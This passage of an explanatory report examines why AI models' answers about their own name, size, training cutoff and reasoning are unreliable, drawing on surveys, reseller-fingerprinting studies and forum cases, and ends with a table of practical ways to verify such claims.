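Li and colleagues also surveyed 208 people about imagined faults. In one question, they asked whether participants would still trust model A's other answers if it replied "I am Model B" when asked who it was. Before any fault, participants chose a total of 591 tasks they would give the model. After each fault, they chose the tasks they would still give it.

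| Imagined fault | Tasks chosen | Change |
|---|---|---|
| States that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 | 510 | −13.7% |
| Answers the same question in two ways | 424 | −28.3% |
| Claims another model's abilities | 387 | −34.5% |
| Claims to be another model | 376 | −36.4% |
| Gives another model's API link | 351 | −40.6% |

The largest fall was for the mistake Spark made with its API link. For educational use, the number of people willing to continue fell from 113 to 43 when the model claimed to be a different model. For entertainment, it rose from 65 to 72, perhaps because some people found the mistake funny.

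These numbers measure what people expect they would do, since nobody in the survey had to stop using a real model. The comparison also depends on one mild example of a logical error. A model that invented a medical dose might have lost more trust than one that gave the wrong name. The questionnaire lists the arithmetic mistake first and the identity questions last, so if everyone answered in that order, some of the fall could be because people got tired and chose fewer tasks.

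The sample was young, with 64% of participants aged 18 to 30, and the study's figures don't always match. According to the text, 86 people used models for writing, but the table lists 120.

Still, the survey gives some idea of how people interpret a wrong name. About 30% thought the likely cause was that the model had plagiarised another one, and 49% said they would be disappointed in the developer. A company can therefore lose customers' trust over a wrong name even if it copied nothing.

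### Checking which model a service runs

In January 2026, a user selected Claude Opus 4.5 in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, and asked the model what it was. It replied that it was Claude Sonnet 4 and gave an exact version code. In a forum post, *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity* (2026), the user asked whether Antigravity was secretly switching to a cheaper model and how anyone could check.

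The user then asked Claude the same question on Anthropic's own site and posted the reply, "Sonnet 4.5", as proof. That reply may well have been correct for the site, but it could not show which model Antigravity was running. The exact version code in the first reply is also weak evidence, because Anthropic publishes these codes and a later model can learn them from its training text.

Even customers who buy directly from a developer get wrong answers about which model they are using. Li and colleagues list complaints from 2023 by programmers who were using GPT-4 through OpenAI's API and got answers naming GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

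Companies that sell access to models have a reason to dismiss such complaints. *claude identity confusion*, a help page from one such company, APIYI, tells customers that a wrong name "does not mean the model is fake", citing the study of 27 models. The general point is right, but Li and colleagues did not test whether resellers deliver the models they advertise, so their study can't show that APIYI or any other seller does.

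Figures from another seller, ZenMux, show how often the right model might give a wrong answer. Its *Data Explorer* lists how often models identify themselves correctly in ten languages. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 100% of the time in German but only 67% in Chinese, and Tencent's hy3-preview ranged from about 1% in French to 98% in Chinese.

A dishonest seller can also fake the expected answer by telling a cheaper model to say that it is Opus, as a Hacker News user quoted by Gjorgjievski pointed out. The cheaper model would then give that name almost every time, while the real Opus 4.8 would fail to do so in about a third of Chinese conversations. For a customer asking in Chinese, a wrong name could therefore be weak evidence that the model is real.

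Some suspicion of resellers is justified, though. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated unofficial services that resell access to closed models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested eight models on each of three services.

Their main method was fingerprinting, which means sending a fixed set of questions and comparing the replies with those of known models. The known model with the closest replies is the likely match. Eleven of the 24 combinations matched a model other than the one advertised.

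| What the replies matched | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | 4 | Sold as GPT-4o mini, matched Qwen2.5-7B |
| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 | Sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| An older version or one without extended reasoning | 3 | Sold as DeepSeek Reasoner, matched DeepSeek Chat |

In four cases, customers may have received a better model than the one they ordered. They did not necessarily pay less, since one service charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Across the three services, price did not predict how far accuracy fell below the official version's.

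Zhang and colleagues tested fingerprinting on six services they set up themselves, three of them honest. It was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest combinations would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance can't explain eleven flagged combinations.

The method is less reliable at naming the substitute. It matched two services' versions of GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from 2024, but on a difficult maths test they scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5. A 9-billion-parameter model from that year could hardly have done so well. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size, scored 3% on the same test. The services may have switched models between tests, or the fingerprint database may not have included the model they used.

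Even the right model can perform badly through a reseller. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test on all three services, but its accuracy on medical questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. A customer who asked the model for its name could have received a correct answer that didn't reveal the problem.

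### Judging how old a model is

Willison (2026) wrote in April that ChatGPT's voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model than people expect. His evidence was that the model, in its own answer, gave April 2024 as its cutoff, which he took to mean "a GPT-4o era model". He was responding to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had observed that voice mode fails very easy questions while OpenAI's best coding model can work for an hour on a large program.

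The conclusion is plausible, especially alongside Karpathy's observation, but the date is weak support for it because Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same month in the comparison by Pęzik and colleagues, and that was nine months too early.

Wrong answers in that comparison were always too early, so a stated cutoff is safer to treat as a rough minimum. Voice mode's training data probably reaches at least April 2024. OpenAI's declared cutoff for GPT-4o in the same comparison is October 2023, so the answer doesn't identify that model either.

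Even a correct training cutoff leaves the release date uncertain. GPT-5 came out more than ten months after its cutoff, and a developer can train a new model on an old collection of text. Testing a model on the intended task is a better way to find out whether it is weak.

The inference from a stated cutoff date is sound if the developer puts the date in the system prompt and keeps it current, or if the model's knowledge matches it. A user could turn off web search and ask voice mode about major events from each month after April 2024. Several correct answers would show that its stated cutoff was too early. If it answered none correctly, Willison's reading would be more convincing, although a cautious model might decline questions it could answer.

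### Quoting a model about itself

Published figures are hard to trace back to a chatbot because writers often leave out their sources. For example, the table of models in the study of identity confusion lists 1,800 billion parameters for GPT-4, 1,560 billion for Gemini and 175 billion for GPT-3.5 Turbo, although OpenAI and Google have not published these sizes.

Li and colleagues used a language model to help extract details from developers' documents, so the model could have supplied the missing figures. The figures could just as easily have come from press reports, since the one for GPT-4 was a well-known rumour. The table by Pęzik and colleagues has the same unsupported figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a reader could take one paper as confirmation of the other.

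Research on questions about other subjects suggests why readers might believe a detailed answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual, legal and mathematical questions. Many participants, especially those who knew little about language models, thought its explanations were at least somewhat faithful to how it had reached its answers.

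In a second study, 308 people answered difficult questions with help from an imaginary model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or links to sources. Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. Links and self-contradictory explanations made them less likely to accept wrong answers.

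Kim and colleagues did not ask about models' specifications. If the effect they found applies there too, a model that adds a paragraph about its layers and training will persuade more people that its parameter count is correct. A link to the model card would help readers more, if the link is real and they open it.

In *Why AI Models Lie About Their Own Version*, an essay on teaching people about AI, O’Byrne (2026) calls "just ask the AI" a "literacy trap". Whether teaching helps is less clear. In *PatchLens*, a test on a similar question, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked 61 people without a background in AI what they are getting when they ask a model "Why did you give that answer?" and it explains its reasoning.

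The correct option was that the model generates the explanation as new text rather than reading it from a record of its internal steps. The wrong options described the explanation as a faithful trace, a summary of the real computation or an entry in an internal log. Lincroft and colleagues report the results for this question only in combination with those for a question about a model that is "99% sure" the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. This pair was among the topics on which users of PatchLens, the study's teaching tool, scored lowest.

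Everyone took the test after a lesson with PatchLens or another tool, so the results don't show what the public believes. They suggest that the point is hard to learn, at least from PatchLens. PatchLens users also tended to overrate their understanding most on the topics where they scored lowest. They got 57% of all the questions right, compared with 67% for users of the other tool, but the study was too small to show which tool taught more.

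Generated explanations can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps another model predict the first model's decisions in similar cases. For the best models, about a third of the predictions that were wrong without the explanation were right with it. This result is not a reason to trust a parameter count that a model states, because a parameter count doesn't depend on the input as a decision does.

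### How answers can enter later training data

Suppose a chatbot invents a parameter count of 600 billion and a user posts the reply on a forum. A developer's software collects the page as training data, and a later model learns the figure. When that model repeats it, a user who searches the web finds the forum post and takes it as confirmation.

Each step is plausible. Developers collect large amounts of web text, people post conversations with chatbots, and models can learn false facts, such as the year 2223 in the OLMo 2 experiment. The spread of names such as ChatGPT and Qwen also fits this account.

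Nobody appears to have traced an invented specification from one model's answer into another model's training data and then into that model's replies. Cases in which a model claims to be a different model don't prove that this happens, because they could also come from deliberate training on a rival's answers or from ordinary articles about famous models. How often it happens is therefore unknown.

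OLMo 2 would be a good model for measuring how much posted chatbot answers affect what later models say about their size, because Ai2 has released its training data. Researchers could search the data for posted conversations in which a chatbot gives its size, then train one small model with them and another without. If the second model gave the figures in those conversations less often, the posts would be a cause.

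### Practical checks

Most of these problems are avoidable if the user looks up the specification and treats the model's answer as a lead to check.

| Claim | Best check | If that isn't possible |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | Buy access from the developer or an official partner | Compare the service's replies with the official model's |
| Parameter count | Model card or configuration file | Leave the figure out, or label it an outside estimate |
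| Context window | The provider's documentation for that service | Send a long prompt and see whether the service accepts it |
| Tokens left | A token counter in the software | Assume less space than the model reports |
| Training cutoff | The developer's documentation | Ask about dated events with web search off |
| Training method | Technical report | Treat the answer as general background |
| Architecture | Configuration file or technical report | Treat the answer as a proposed design |

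A long prompt tests only the service that receives it. If a service accepts a prompt of 300,000 tokens, its limit is at least that high, unless its software silently shortens the prompt. Asking the model to repeat a fact placed near the beginning can reveal this shortening, because the model can't repeat text that the software has removed.

Asking the question several times is useful but limited. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 slightly different wordings for each. They scored consistency as the chance that two randomly chosen answers agree. If a model gave its size as 70 billion parameters in 24 of 32 replies and 7 billion in the other eight, its score would be

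(24/32)² + (8/32)² = 62.5%.

In July 2023, GPT-4 gave the right date 54.4% of the time. When all 32 answers agreed, it was right 90.8% of the time. Falcon-7B, a much weaker model, gave fully consistent answers for 20 people and was right about only one of them. For a parameter count, complete agreement is probably even weaker evidence, because some sizes are common guesses.

Researchers who have to use a reseller need to test it more than once, because it can change models at any time. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking it at least 24 fingerprinting questions before a study starts, then a smaller set every day or every few thousand requests. They also advise researchers to publish the service's address, the advertised model version, the dates and the raw replies.

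A writer who quotes a model about itself should record the exact question, the language, the model selected, the service, and whether web search was on, and should make clear that any figure is the model's answer. The writer can accurately report that Claude gave its size as 600 billion parameters even if the number is wrong, but needs a source other than Claude to state that it has 600 billion parameters.
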